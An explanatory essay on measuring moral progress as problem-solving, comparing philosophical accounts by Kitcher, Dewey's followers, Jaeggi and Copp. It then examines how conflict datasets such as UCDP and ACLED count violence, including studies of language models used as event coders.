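# Measuring moral progress as problem-solving: conflict, grievance and unmet need as indicators

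## What does it mean to say that morality solves problems?

Moral progress is improvement in the moral beliefs, rules and practices of a person or a society. The usual examples are the abolition of slavery and the change from treating women as the property of fathers and husbands to letting them decide for themselves. Few people now dispute these examples, but explaining what makes them improvements rather than mere changes is harder.

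One answer is the functional view, which holds that morality is a practice with a purpose. People who live together get in one another's way, and moral rules help them cope with that. On this view, morality improves when it serves its purpose better. Supporters disagree about what exactly that purpose is, but they broadly agree that a moral problem is a difficulty in living together that calls for a change in rules, practices or values, and that moral progress consists in solving such problems.

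### Progress from and progress towards

The American philosopher John Dewey (1859–1952) thought that moral improvement works like medicine. A doctor can treat a patient without a single picture of perfect health for everybody. She finds out what is wrong with this patient, draws on what medicine has learned from other cases, and can tell afterwards whether the patient breathes more easily. She can therefore recognise improvement without measuring the distance to a fixed goal. Similarly, Dewey thought that people work out what to do next by studying the defects of their situation, not by consulting an infinitely distant ideal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly describes his ethics as giving up the search for an ultimate end or a supreme principle.

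Philip Kitcher (2012), in *Précis of The Ethical Project*, a summary of his book on the origins of ethics, uses transport to illustrate progress as problem-solving. People first wanted to reach places faster and more easily. Cars, ships and aircraft helped but created new difficulties, so engineers and governments added better road surfaces, traffic signals, driver training and insurance. All of these changes were progress, and people could make them without an idea of the perfect transport system. In the abstract of a lecture at Temple University, Kitcher calls progress towards a goal "teleological" and progress out of present problems "pragmatic", and argues that even science makes pragmatic progress.

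The comparison with medicine is limited because people often disagree about whether there is a moral problem at all. Even without an ideal of perfect health, Dewey's doctor must judge that breathlessness is an ailment. That judgment is usually easy, because the patient has come in to complain.

### Kitcher's history of ethics

Kitcher grounds his version of the functional view in prehistory, starting with what he calls psychological altruism. An animal is a psychological altruist if it adjusts its wishes, emotions and intentions to those it perceives in another animal, and does not do so to get what it already wanted. Chimpanzees and bonobos need some of this capacity to live in their mixed groups, and so did the ancestors of human beings, who probably lived in much the same way. But the capacity is limited, and an animal that responds to an ally may ignore a rival, or forget the ally when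 something tempting comes along. Kitcher calls it an altruism failure when members of a group do not respond to the wishes or needs of others in it. These failures lead to fights, after which the animals spend hours grooming one another to restore the peace. Life of this kind is tense, wastes time and keeps groups small.

Human beings found an easier remedy when they acquired a capacity for "normative guidance", which at its crudest was the ability to tell oneself not to do something that would cause trouble. At first, people restrained themselves out of fear of the consequences. Later groups added awe of ancestors and gods, solidarity, and pride in fitting in, building up what people now call a conscience. The first rules were probably very simple: share what is scarce, and do not start violence. Kitcher calls the result a social technology and says that its original function was to remedy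 altruism failures.

The technology's success then gave it further functions. The rule that everyone ought to have enough gave people a reason to produce more, so they divided the labour and stored food for bad seasons. They could also gain by trading with neighbouring bands, which required rules that protected outsiders, at least during visits. Specialised work required training, which led people to value industry, obedience and courage. In time people wanted to develop their talents and contribute something, as well as to have food and safety. By about 5,000 years ago they were living in far larger societies and had written down some of their rules.

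The later functions of ethics can conflict with the first one. The early rules kept the members of a band roughly equal, whereas specialisation made some people much better off than others. Kitcher calls this functional conflict, and compares it to the conflict between speed and safety in transport. He defines ethical progress as fulfilling the functions of ethics, original and derived, more thoroughly and more efficiently, but that definition settles a case only when the functions do not conflict. When they do, a strict test (like the Pareto criterion in economics) would count a change as progress only if no function suffers, and a lax test would count it as long as some function gains, even if others suffer. Kitcher rejects both tests. He thinks that people have to weigh the packages of gains and losses together, and he proposes rules for that discussion. Measuring progress across several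 functions therefore requires somebody to decide how much each of them counts, whereas one scale might be enough for a single function.

Kitcher offers this history as a "how possibly" explanation, because the evidence from the Stone Age is too thin to establish what happened. He aims for a story that fits the evidence and shows that morality could have arisen without divine revelation or a special faculty for perceiving values. In Mantzavinos (2012), *The Ethical Project. A Dialogue*, an imaginary student objects to an imaginary Kitcher that a story about invisible angels helping the egalitarian bands would fit the evidence too. The student also offers a better alternative, in which people copied whoever was doing well and groups with useful rules grew, without collective deliberation. Braddock and Rosenberg (2012), in *Reconstruction in Moral Philosophy?*, argue that the history of morality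 starts well before the altruism failures that Kitcher dates to about 50,000 years ago, and doubt that long-term moral progress is likely.

These objections are serious even if the history is offered only as a "how possibly" account, because a claim about the original function of ethics depends on what actually happened. Suppose that rules of conduct first arose to keep sick people away from the food. Then remedying altruism failures was not the original function of ethics. Altruism failures would be no harder to observe, but a defender of the view would have to argue that remedying them is worth doing now, whether or not it was the original function. That argument is reasonable, but it is a value judgment, and the history was supposed to provide a firmer basis.

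### Which comes first, progress or truth?

The main alternative to the functional view is moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. A realist can say that moral progress is the discovery of moral truths, much as progress in astronomy is the discovery of truths about the planets. This explains why abolition was more than a change in attitudes, since slavery was wrong even when most people approved of it, and the abolitionists discovered that it was. A realist can also say clearly that a society is unjust if it keeps the peace by frightening its victims into silence, even though it may have few visible problems.

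Kitcher objects that nobody can find the moment of discovery. His test case is John Woolman, an eighteenth-century Quaker and one of the first campaigners against slavery in the American colonies. Woolman's employer asked him to draw up a contract for the sale of an enslaved woman. He did it, and felt uneasy. Röntgen discovered X-rays because he saw a screen glow, and it is easy to connect what he saw with what he came to believe. Kitcher finds nothing comparable in Woolman's case. Thousands of Woolman's contemporaries did similar things every day without unease, and nothing about his feeling showed that it was the morally correct one. A formal test, such as Kant's demand that one act only on principles that could hold as universal laws, would not have helped either. There is no sign that Woolman used one, and if he had, the disagreement around him would have been a reason to wonder whether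 he had applied it properly. Change came through years of argument with other Quakers.

Kitcher therefore reverses the usual order by defining moral truth in terms of progress. On his definition, a moral statement is true if the matching rule entered moral practice through a progressive change and would survive an indefinite series of further progressive changes. "It is wrong to initiate violence" is a likely candidate. Some moral questions may have no true answer, because two traditions could each improve forever without converging.

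A realist can reject the claim that no moment of moral discovery can be found. Rottschaefer (2012), in *The Moral Realism of Pragmatic Naturalism*, returns to an old dispute about a passer-by who sees some youths burning a cat and judges that they are doing wrong. Nicholas Sturgeon held that the act's wrongness helps explain the judgment, while Gilbert Harman held that the passer-by's upbringing explains it entirely. Rottschaefer considers the dispute a stalemate and tries to resolve it with research on how children acquire a conscience. Psychologists have found that children internalize a norm most reliably when parents point out what the child's action has done to someone else, rather than threatening, punishing or withdrawing affection. If a girl hits her baby brother, for example, his distress helps teach her that hitting is wrong. Rottschaefer concludes that facts outside the learner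 help explain moral beliefs, and he suggests that Woolman's unease was a response to facts of the same sort.

The research supports less than Rottschaefer needs. It shows that harm plays a causal role in moral learning, but Harman could accept this and still deny that wrongness has any effect beyond that of the harm. Rottschaefer admits that his suggestion about Woolman is an empirical conjecture, and Woolman's journal provides little support for it, since Kitcher reports that it contains no graphic descriptions of how slaves were treated. Still, Rottschaefer and Kitcher are closer than their labels imply. Rottschaefer agrees that progress is an increase of moral value in the world, not a growing stock of truths, and both look for moral trouble in what people visibly do to each other.

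### Turning the idea into numbers

Operationalizing a concept means specifying what to observe and how to turn the observations into a value, so that different people who follow the procedure get roughly the same result. The value often serves as an indicator, a measurable quantity used as evidence of something that nobody can measure directly. Body temperature is a good indicator of infection, but it also illustrates most of the ways an indicator can mislead. Some patients have an infection without a fever, and others are hot because they have been running. A drug can also lower a patient's temperature without treating the infection.

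An indicator is valid to the extent that differences in its value reflect differences in what it is meant to measure. A consistent indicator can still be invalid. A thermometer can give the same reading ten times and still provide poor evidence of infection, though a doctor who doubts it can order a blood test. Researchers have no agreed, independent measure of moral progress against which to check a proposed indicator. The case for any such indicator therefore rests heavily on a theory of what moral progress is, and careful data collection can't make up for a weak theory.

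The functional view looks more promising for measuring moral progress. To measure progress as the discovery of moral truths, a researcher would first need a list of those truths, or an accepted method for finding them, and could then check how many of them a society believes. Philosophers have not agreed on either. Opinion surveys cannot replace them, because they record how many people hold a belief without showing whether it is true. On the functional view, the researcher needs no such list. She can compare a society before and after a change to see whether its problems have eased, because problems have observable effects. Kitcher says that the earliest human groups would have felt theirs as recurrent social tension, long before anyone could identify the cause. Wallimann-Helmer, in *Self-Conceptions and Evolution*, reads him as treating ethics as a mechanism for reducing social conflict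 and the risk of instability. Researchers can try to count conflicts themselves or with a computer program.

The same commentator warns that if moral rules can at best solve the problems of a particular group at a particular time, there is no objective standard for progress in ethics. We could still say that one town handles its disputes better than it did ten years ago, but a ranking of societies across the centuries would be very hard to defend.

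One question is whether the functional view yields quantities that an AI system could compute. The obvious candidates are rates of open conflict (observable disputes or violence, such as riots and strikes), grievance (people's belief that they are being wronged, whether or not they act on it) and unmet need (the lack of something a person requires to avoid serious harm).

The second question is whether deciding what counts as a problem brings back the disputed values that the view was meant to avoid. Woolman's case gives some reason to think it does. According to Kitcher, Woolman's insight was that selling human beings could count as an altruism failure, which his contemporaries denied. To include the slaves in a count of altruism failures, a researcher would have had to side with Woolman from the start, because his contemporaries' standards left them out. In *Moral Progress as Liberal Hegemony*,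 Fuerstein makes a similar argument against Dewey and the German philosopher Rahel Jaeggi, who also explains progress in terms of problems. He argues that Dewey's account depends on openly embracing liberal principles, and he doubts that Jaeggi can avoid the same dependence.

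## What would have to be measured?

To measure moral progress on Kitcher's account, a researcher has to decide whether to measure altruism failures or their social costs. Buchanan (2012), in *The Open-ended Normativity of the Ethical*, argues that Kitcher describes the function of ethics in two different ways. In some passages, ethics remedies altruism failures in order to spare the group their consequences, such as fights, tension and hours of peacemaking, which Buchanan calls social costs. In other passages, ethics remedies altruism failures whether or not they have social costs. The two measures can give different results, because a society can reduce its social costs without remedying any altruism failures.

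### Conflict or unanswered need

Buchanan's test case is an elite that rules by fear, ignoring what its subjects want and severely punishing anyone who makes trouble. If the punishments work, there is little open conflict. Anyone who thinks ethics exists to avoid social costs would have to call this a solution, though perhaps one that takes a lot of resources. Kitcher refuses to, saying in *The Ethical Project* that such rulers treat only the symptoms of altruism failures and that their rule falls outside the ethical project altogether. Buchanan points out that Kitcher can say this only if the function of ethics is to remedy the failures themselves.

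To measure social costs, a researcher would count fights, riots, strikes and killings, and add what the society spends on preventing them, since a government can keep riots rare by employing many soldiers. To measure altruism failures directly, she would have to find wishes and needs that nobody responded to, including those of people who never protested, because conflict could fall for decades under a rule of fear while unanswered needs multiplied.

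Buchanan also explains why the two are easy to confuse. Kitcher assumes that in the earliest human bands every adult could threaten to stop cooperating, and that the band could not do without anyone. Each adult therefore had something like a veto over new rules, and the band could keep everyone's cooperation only by responding to their wishes. In a band like that, the amount of conflict would be a fair measure of the amount of neglect. But Kitcher accepts that this equality ended thousands of years ago. Since then, conflict has been a good guide to unanswered need only where neglected people can make trouble.

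Buchanan and Kitcher disagree even about whether people were originally equal. Buchanan notes that women are much worse off than men in many of the premodern societies that anthropologists have studied, and that a band could more easily ignore a weak member, who depended on it for survival, than its best hunter. Kitcher relies on studies of the !Kung, a hunter-gatherer people of southern Africa who go to great lengths to keep one another equal. The disagreement hardly matters for measuring present-day societies, since both philosophers agree that power is now very unequal.

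The gap between conflict and need is probably widest globally. Buchanan observes that the richest people have been remarkably good at protecting themselves from the harms of global inequality. A count of conflict in rich countries would barely reflect the hunger of people far away, who can do little to disturb them. Such a count weights people by the trouble they can cause. This comes close to the old idea Buchanan calls morality as self-interested reciprocity, that people have moral standing only because they can help or harm others. He regards the modern human rights movement as a direct rejection of that idea, so a measure that depends on it is a poor guide to moral progress.

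### Kitcher's reply

Kitcher (2012), in *Afterthoughts. Reply to Comments*, denies that he has confused two functions. He compares social tension to pain, and the limited altruism of human beings to the disease that causes it. He argues that failures to respond to others were so frequent, and upset so many different plans, that early groups had to deal with the cause, much as a doctor has to treat a parasitic infection at its source.

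Buchanan also suspects that Kitcher has built a moral standard into his starting point. Kitcher meant to explain how morality arose from something that was not yet moral, but remedying altruism failures as such seems to mean acknowledging everybody's wishes for their own sake, which already looks like a moral commitment. Kitcher answers that an altruism failure is simply a lack of responsiveness, and that the concept doesn't require people to give everyone's wishes equal weight. The members of early bands had to consider everyone because of their circumstances, and they negotiated what form their response would take.

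This reply contains the beginnings of a measure. Kitcher describes a person's altruism by its intensity (how much weight she gives to others' desires), its range (which people she responds to at all) and its scope (in which situations she does so). In principle, a researcher could record the weight each person gives to every other person's desires in every kind of situation, from 0 if she ignores them to 1 if she treats them like her own. This would be an enormous task, since a group of around 80, the size Kitcher thinks early groups were, would require 80 × 79 = 6,320 weights for a single kind of situation.

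Even a complete table of weights would not show which low weights are failures. A person who ignores her neighbour's wish to beat his son has done nothing wrong. Kitcher allows for this by saying that groups sort desires into those they can endorse and those that are "contaminated", so the researcher would need the results of that sorting before counting failures. She would also need a threshold for how much weight is enough. Buchanan points out that if everyone's wishes need only receive some weight, a vast range of rules would pass, including extremely unequal ones. A society could then have no altruism failures while giving the wishes of its poorest members a weight of 0.01.

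Kitcher imagines that in a world without altruism failures, some people would still not get what they want, but they would understand the reasons and identify with them. A researcher would have to distinguish this understanding from resignation, and the two may look much the same in a survey.

Kitcher says that the problems ethics responds to have a subjective side, because they frustrate the people who have them, and an objective side, because the same conditions would frustrate almost anyone. A researcher can therefore look beyond complaints and ask whether a condition would frustrate almost anyone. Kitcher thinks ordinary observation can answer this, just as it can establish that human beings normally have 23 pairs of chromosomes. That is plausible for hunger and violence, but less so for being confined to housework, which some people choose and others find unbearable.

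The reply makes clear that Kitcher's view requires measuring unanswered need, and that conflict is one kind of evidence for it. Buchanan's historical question remains largely open, since Kitcher admits that he has not explained how progressive changes come about, or why rulers who can suppress conflict would address the needs behind it. He says he only has to explain what progress consists in, and a researcher who wants to measure progress can accept that.

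### Trouble and satisfaction

Dewey's followers start from people's experience of their lives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, Dewey thought that people should test a value judgment by living by it. They can then see whether it solves their problems with acceptable side effects, whether it helps them with new problems, and whether a different judgment would give more satisfactory results. His followers have developed different parts of this test.

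Amanda Roth argues that a problem begins with trouble that people experience. She defines problem-resolution as overcoming that trouble while giving proper weight to every relevant value. The first half of this definition suggests a straightforward measure of how many people are in trouble, how badly and for how long. A researcher could survey people, have them keep diaries, or read their complaints to the authorities.

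The second half is harder to measure. Suppose residents complain about noise from a youth club, and the town closes it. The complaints stop, and a count of experienced trouble would probably show an improvement. But on Roth's definition, the town has resolved the problem only if it also gave due weight to whatever good the club did, and no count of complaints can establish that. The teenagers may have had nobody to complain to, or may not have realized they could.

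Michael Fuerstein reads Dewey as requiring more for moral progress than an absence of trouble. On his reading, a society makes progress when its members become more satisfied with the social order after thinking about it carefully, with good information and with sympathy for others whose lives it affects. He calls this "deep satisfaction". It excludes the contentment of someone who likes the present arrangements because she believes false things about them or has never considered what they do to other people.

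An ordinary satisfaction survey would therefore measure the wrong thing. In Fuerstein's history of the women's movement, the growth of cities, wartime shortages of men and the spread of office work gave women new opportunities in the twentieth century, which made the old restrictions more frustrating. A survey might have found women growing less satisfied while their position improved. A researcher could try to get closer to deep satisfaction by bringing together a random sample of citizens, giving them good information, letting them hear from one another, and surveying them again at the end. But Fuerstein's standard also depends on what people would think if they could speak freely and as equals, and a weekend meeting can't create those conditions in a society that lacks them.

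The timing of the survey matters too. In *Democratic Experiments*, Fuerstein describes reformers who used what power they had to make changes, which then seem to have helped produce agreement. He takes such cases as evidence that people learn from acting on their moral beliefs over time, not only from discussing them beforehand. A survey just before such a reform would have recorded widespread opposition, and the same survey some years later might have recorded support. On Fuerstein's standard, the later answers are better evidence because people then know what the change is like. But they are also less independent, because the reform may have changed the standards by which people judge it. If people come to accept a bad reform in the same way, a researcher using a later survey will count it as progress unless they also check that respondents are well informed and free to object.

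### Learning and cooperation

In *Précis*, a summary of her book *Progress and Regression*, Jaeggi (2025) looks for progress in the way a society changes. She distinguishes two levels of problem. If people in a farming society are starving after months without rain, the shortage of food is a first-order problem. If droughts are common there and the society still has not built storehouses, its inability to respond to the shortage is also a problem, of the second order, because something in its institutions, habits or beliefs keeps it from learning. In her modern example, from 2022, the governor of Utah responded to the human-caused drying up of the Colorado River by calling on people to pray.

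Jaeggi argues that social progress takes place only at the level of second-order problems. A society must have "learned to learn", and solving a problem now and then is not enough. This rules out the most obvious measure, the number of people who die of hunger, because that number can fall after a few years of good rain without the society having learned anything. Similarly, Jaeggi thinks it would be odd to say that someone who wakes up one morning able to fly has made progress in flying, because that person never learned it.

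A better indicator would compare a society's responses to similar shocks. For example, three equally severe droughts, ten years apart, might kill 10,000, 9,000 and 1,000 people. A researcher would then try to find out why deaths fell so much between the second and third. If the government held an inquiry after the second drought and built storehouses, that is some evidence that the society learned. The evidence is much weaker if a foreign army happened to be distributing food during the third. The researcher would also want to know how the society handles problems it hasn't met before, since storehouses do nothing against a flood.

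A researcher also must not look for one particular solution. Jaeggi mentions that medieval Europeans brewed beer because clean drinking water was scarce, while people in Korea made soup. Someone who counted only breweries would wrongly conclude that the Koreans had done nothing about their water.

Jaeggi probably would not accept any of these numbers as a measure of progress. She says that the experience a society accumulates should not be thought of as a quantity, and that learning is unlike filling a glass because the glass itself changes. But this does not rule out numbers as evidence. A more practical difficulty is that societies reveal their capacity to learn mainly in crises, so a country that has had none for fifty years provides little evidence. Critics also doubt that anyone can identify learning without first deciding which lessons are right.

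David Copp's view of morality gives measurement a larger role. In *Is Society-Centered Moral Theory a Contemporary Version of Natural Law Theory?*, he holds that the point of morality is to enable people in a society to get along, cope with the difficulties they share, and cooperate so that they can meet their needs and live flourishing lives. Some moral codes would serve this purpose better than others if people adopted them. On his view, a code is justified for a society if and only if it would be rational for the society to choose it over any other as its shared moral code. Moral truths then express, roughly, what the justified code implies, so if that code prohibits theft, theft is wrong.

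A researcher could start with rates of violence as some evidence of how well people get along, losses in floods and epidemics as evidence of how well they cope, and rates of hunger and untreated illness as evidence of whether they meet their needs. But these figures reflect the effects of the moral code combined with those of everything else, such as the climate, neighbouring societies and the price of oil. Copp's theory requires a comparison with how the same society would do under a different code. The best available evidence would come from similar societies with different rules, or from a single society before and after it changed a rule. The researcher would also have to find out which rules people actually follow, since rules that nobody follows can't help people cooperate.

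Copp, for example, finds it plausible that people's ability to thrive depends to some extent on torture being rare, and treats this as an empirical generalization. It is probably true, but measuring how much the rarity of torture contributes to a society's success is difficult, because governments that torture tend to do other harmful things as well, and nobody can assign torture to countries at random.

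The quantities that follow from these views overlap, but none of them can replace the others.

| View | Quantity | Data source | What the quantity would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitcher, if ethics serves to avoid social costs | Open conflict, plus the effort spent on keeping the peace | News reports, police and court records, public budgets | The needs of people too weak or frightened to make trouble |
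| Kitcher, as he explains himself in his reply | Wishes and needs to which others do not respond | Household surveys, interviews, direct observation | Wishes that people have given up |
| Roth | Trouble that people experience | Surveys, diaries, complaints | Harm that nobody notices, and values lost in ending the trouble |
| Dewey, as Fuerstein reads him | Informed, reflective satisfaction with the social order | Surveys before and after discussion, repeated some years after a reform | What people would think if they were free and equal |
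| Jaeggi | Capacity to deal with second-order problems | Records of how institutions responded to successive crises | Present suffering, and the capacity of societies without recent crises |
| Copp | How well people get along, cope and meet their needs under one code compared with others | Statistics on violence, health and poverty in similar societies | The effects of codes that nobody has tried |

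### What is one problem?

If progress consists in solving problems, we could count the problems directly instead of using these substitutes. Larry Laudan, an American philosopher of science, proposed something like this for scientific theories in the 1970s. His book *Progress and Its Problems* argues that science aims to solve problems and that scientists should judge a theory by how effectively it does so. *In Praise of Truth and Substantive Rationality*, a commentary on the book, explains that this effectiveness depends on the number and importance of the problems solved. Laudan then subtracts the difficulties that the theory leaves or creates, also weighted by importance.

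Applied to a society, the measure would look like this:

*progress = total importance of the problems solved − total importance of the problems left or created*

The subtraction is sensible because it keeps a society from earning credit for a solution that creates worse problems than it solves. Kitcher and Jaeggi both stress that solutions tend to produce new problems. To use the formula, though, a researcher needs a list of problems, a way to tell whether each one has been solved, and a number for its importance. Laudan offers scientists some guidance on importance. Scientists in the same field also tend to agree on many of the problems they face, more than people in the same society do.

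A count of solutions measures moral progress only after somebody has decided which problems belong on the list, and that decision is difficult even before anyone assigns weights. *Some Problems about Solving Problems*, another response to Laudan, grants that science solves problems but adds that cooks and Zen masters do so too. Any action can count as solving some problem, even if it is only the problem of how to pass the time. If that is right, a busy society will always have solved a great many problems. Some solutions will also be appalling. Slave patrols in the American South, for example, solved a problem for slaveholders, whose slaves kept escaping.

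Even people who agree on which problems to count may disagree about where one problem ends and the next begins. Roth gives the example of women and work. In the 1970s many women who wanted a career faced employers, and often husbands, who thought they belonged at home. Today far more women have careers, but many of them still do most of the housework and childcare. These may be two problems, in which case society has largely solved women's exclusion from careers and now has to deal with their double burden. Or they may be a single problem, that women cannot combine work and family on the same terms as men, which society has not solved in fifty years.

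The score can change a lot depending on whether two related problems are counted separately or as one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the exclusion of women from careers has an importance of 5 and the double burden an importance of 3. If they are two problems, society has solved the first but not the second, so its score is 5 − 3 = 2. If they are a single problem with an importance of 8, society has not solved it, so its score is −8, even though women's lives are the same in both cases.

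Partial credit would remove the discrepancy. If the single problem is five-eighths solved, society gains 5 points for the part it has solved and loses 3 for the part that remains, which again makes 2. The number of problems then no longer affects the score, provided that the importance of the parts adds up to the importance of the whole. But calling the problem "five-eighths solved" requires a common unit for being shut out of a career and doing the laundry at ten at night. The parts may also fail to add up, because having no career and having no help at home can each make the other worse.

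A researcher who gives partial credit is also adding up amounts of trouble rather than counting problems, so she doesn't have to decide where one problem ends and another begins. For women and work, she might record how many women want a job and cannot get one, and how many hours of housework men and women do each week. Two researchers could agree on those figures even if they disagreed about whether this is one problem or two. They would disagree about the measurement only if they had to combine the figures into a single score, because they would then have to decide how many hours of housework are as bad as a lost career.

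## How well can open conflict be counted?

Open conflict should be the easiest of these quantities to count, because a battle or riot happens on a particular day in a particular place and somebody usually writes about it. Two organisations publish the best-known counts. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), at Uppsala University in Sweden, covers organised violence that kills people, with data going back to 1946. Armed Conflict Location and Event Data (ACLED), a non-profit, covers political violence as well as riots and protests, including peaceful ones. Their figures for 2025 differ enough that one could argue either that conflict rose sharply that year or that it held steady.

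### From news reports to a number

Counts of a country's conflict rely mostly on news reports. ACLED also draws on governments and non-governmental organisations, according to *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026). *From Newswire to Nexus* (2025) describes how UCDP's staff read newswire articles and code them by hand.

She then has to find the events in the text and classify each one. ACLED uses six types: battles, explosions, violence against civilians, protests, riots and "strategic developments". The distinctions between types can be subtle. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an Algerian human rights activist on hunger strike. Under PLOVER, a widely used set of coding rules, announcing the hunger strike is a threat, carrying it out is a protest, and ending it after negotiations is an act of cooperation. Someone who searched the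 news for "hunger strike" might count all three as conflicts.

Several newspapers may report the same killing, so the researcher also has to remove duplicates. Anderson, Benítez and colleagues (2025), in *Using LLMs to create analytical datasets*, did this for 235,000 scanned articles about violence in Colombia. They checked 2,245 articles by hand and found that 734 described only 189 events, so counting articles would have nearly quadrupled the number of those events. They then trained a program to recognise duplicates in the rest. In tests it caught 95 percent of the true duplicates but also mistook 28 percent of unrelated pairs for duplicates. They made it stricter until it removed roughly the share of articles that their hand check had suggested were duplicates. The total may therefore be about right even if some killings were wrongly removed as duplicates and others were counted twice.

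This problem can be worse in automated databases. GDELT, which a computer program compiles from thousands of news outlets, has a separate row for each pair of actors in a news event and for each type of action. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* warns that counting the rows will greatly overstate the amount of news.

Each event also needs a date and a place, but a report from a remote area may include only the province. Finally, the researcher divides the totals by population to make countries comparable. If 500 people die in a country of 5 million and 2,000 die in a country of 100 million, the smaller country has fewer deaths but five times the death rate, 10 per 100,000 people instead of 2. Dividing by population works less well for protests, because in a plain count of events, a march of 200 people and a march of 200,000 each count as one.

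### Did conflict rise in 2025?

Uppsala University's UCDP divides organised violence into three categories. State-based conflict has a government on at least one side, non-state conflict takes place between groups such as drug cartels, and one-sided violence is violence against civilians. *UCDP* (2026) reports 65 state-based conflicts in 2025, more than in any other year since 1946. Eight were between states. Thirteen were wars, which UCDP defines as conflicts with at least 1,000 battle-related deaths in a calendar year.

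Organised violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025, or roughly 3 in every 100,000 worldwide. About 153,000 of them died in state-based conflicts, according to *Conflict Trends* (Rustad, 2026), a Peace Research Institute Oslo report that uses UCDP data. The war between Russia and Ukraine accounted for 94,700 of those deaths. One-sided violence killed another 76,500 people, over five times as many as the year before, and non-state conflict killed 14,500.

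ACLED's *Conflict Index* covers nearly the same period, from 1 December 2024 to 28 November 2025. It reports 204,605 violent events and, by a conservative estimate, more than 240,000 deaths.

| | UCDP | ACLED |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Organised violence | Political violence, riots and protests |
| Minimum | 25 deaths in a calendar year | None |
| Latest annual count | 65 state-based conflicts | 204,605 violent events |
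| Latest annual deaths | About 244,600 | More than 240,000 |
| Change from the year before | Deaths up 31 percent | Violent events down 2 percent |

The two totals for deaths are close, but the trends differ. OPB's *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (2026) puts deaths in 2024 at 187,000, which means UCDP's total rose 31 percent. ACLED's count of violent events fell slightly, from 208,219, and its head, Raleigh (2025), describes conflict in *Raleigh Report* as having stabilised after doubling since 2019. Both accounts can be correct, because a massacre can add thousands of deaths but only a few events. Deaths from one-sided violence were the highest since 1994, which UCDP's analysts attribute mainly to the massacres in El Fasher, a city in Sudan that a paramilitary force captured in 2025.

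The rise of 31 percent also depends on which figure for 2024 one uses. UCDP's first annual article on that year, *Organized violence 1989–2024, and the challenges of identifying civilian victims* (Davies, Pettersson and colleagues, 2025), put the total at almost 160,000 deaths. Measured against that figure, deaths rose by 53 percent. The 2024 total has since grown, presumably because more information came in, and the 2025 total may grow too, so it is hard to say which comparison is fairer.

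*LEMONADE* (Semnani, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that ACLED recorded 344,116 events of all types in the 13 months to January 2025, or about 318,000 a year. ACLED's *Conflict Index* counts only about 208,000 for a similar period. Most of the difference probably consists of protests and other events without violence, and including them raises the total by about half.

ACLED also ranks countries by combining deadliness, danger to civilians, the geographic spread of violence and the number of armed groups. Ukraine had the deadliest war of 2025, but the Kyiv Independent notes that other countries rank higher for conflict intensity because only two armies are fighting in Ukraine. A ranking based mainly on deaths would order the countries differently.

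### Ten small conflicts and one large one

UCDP counts two adversaries as being in conflict only if their fighting kills at least 25 people in a calendar year. Two countries that each have 200 deaths from fighting in a year can therefore have different numbers of conflicts. If the deaths in one country are spread evenly across ten separate pairs of armed groups, UCDP counts no conflicts there, but it counts one in the other country if a single pair's fighting caused all 200 deaths.

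If UCDP lowered its threshold to 20 deaths, the first country would have ten conflicts and the second would still have one. The first country would go from looking more peaceful than its neighbour to having ten times as many recorded conflicts, though the violence there would be the same. The count also depends on when people die, because UCDP totals deaths by calendar year. Two groups that kill 20 people in December and 20 more in January have killed 40 in two months, but they have not reached 25 in either year.

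A threshold is useful because small clashes are harder to verify and coders have limited time. The researcher could avoid the problem by counting deaths instead of conflicts, for the same reason that adding up amounts of trouble is safer than counting problems. But she would have to include deaths below the threshold, or her total would be 0 for the first country and 200 for the second.

In *Measurement issues in conflict event data*, Öberg and Yilmaz re-examine cases that critics had used to show how UCDP and ACLED differ. They attribute most of the differences to minor coding rules and to how strictly each organisation judges its sources, not mainly to thresholds, and some to the critics' misreporting of UCDP's data. Öberg directs UCDP, so he is not a neutral judge. He makes a stronger point in *Measurement Sophistry* (Öberg 2025), a reply to an assessment of four conflict datasets by Raleigh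 and two colleagues. Finding the most accurate dataset requires something close to a true record of events to compare them with, and Raleigh and her colleagues used ACLED as that record. Nobody has a true record for the whole world, so researchers can show that two counts differ much more easily than they can show which is better.

### Language models as coders

Coding events by hand is expensive. ACLED employs about 200 regional experts, and their work goes through several rounds of review. Language models could do much of the reading, and researchers tested them on several parts of the job in 2025 and 2026.

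Semnani and colleagues, some of whom work at ACLED, built the broadest test, with 39,786 events from news articles in 20 languages. They scored models by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a model finds most of the right answers and gives few wrong ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had no special training for the task, scored 79.6 at choosing among 25 types of event. When it also had to extract the details and identify the people and groups involved, its score fell to 58.3. A much smaller model that they trained on ACLED's data scored 78.4 on the full task.

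The trained model scored 84.5 at identifying actors that appeared in its training data, but only 12.6 for actors that did not. The best score by any system on new actors was 30.4. This is a serious weakness, because armed groups split, merge and change their names. Some of the high scores also came from easy material. Nearly all the Korean events were peaceful protests, so a program that always answered "peaceful protest" would have scored 98.8 on them. Semnani and colleagues conclude that the best models could help the people who monitor news in many languages, but not replace them. They did not test whether the models can tell that two articles describe the same event.

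Anderson and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, a cheaper model, on their Colombian articles and checked 514 of its answers by hand. It gave the right location in 507 cases and the right armed group in 489. It got the number of victims wrong in 53, usually because the article mentioned several kinds of victim. When one article reported 14 people dead and 23 injured, the model counted only the 14 dead. It also had trouble with articles that covered several attacks, so the researchers left those articles out. In four cases the scan was unreadable and the model made up the answers. Researchers can screen out bad scans, as this team did, but invented events are worrying in a count of conflict because they look like real ones.

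Muki and Owolabi (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, tested smaller models on 1,000 ACLED events from Nigeria and 1,000 from Cameroon. Four general-purpose models agreed with ACLED's label 62 to 79 percent of the time. Two models that Muki and Owolabi had trained on ACLED's African data agreed 94 to 97 percent of the time. These figures probably overstate the models' ability, because the models were given ACLED's own short descriptions of the events and did not have to find the events in the news.

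The general-purpose models tended to err in one direction. Google's Gemma labelled 18 percent of the battles in Cameroon as violence against civilians and never made the opposite mistake. Adding "using excessive force" to descriptions of Nigerian events changed the label in 19 percent of cases, compared with 4 percent for neutral additions. A government or rebel group could therefore influence the labels through the wording of its press releases.

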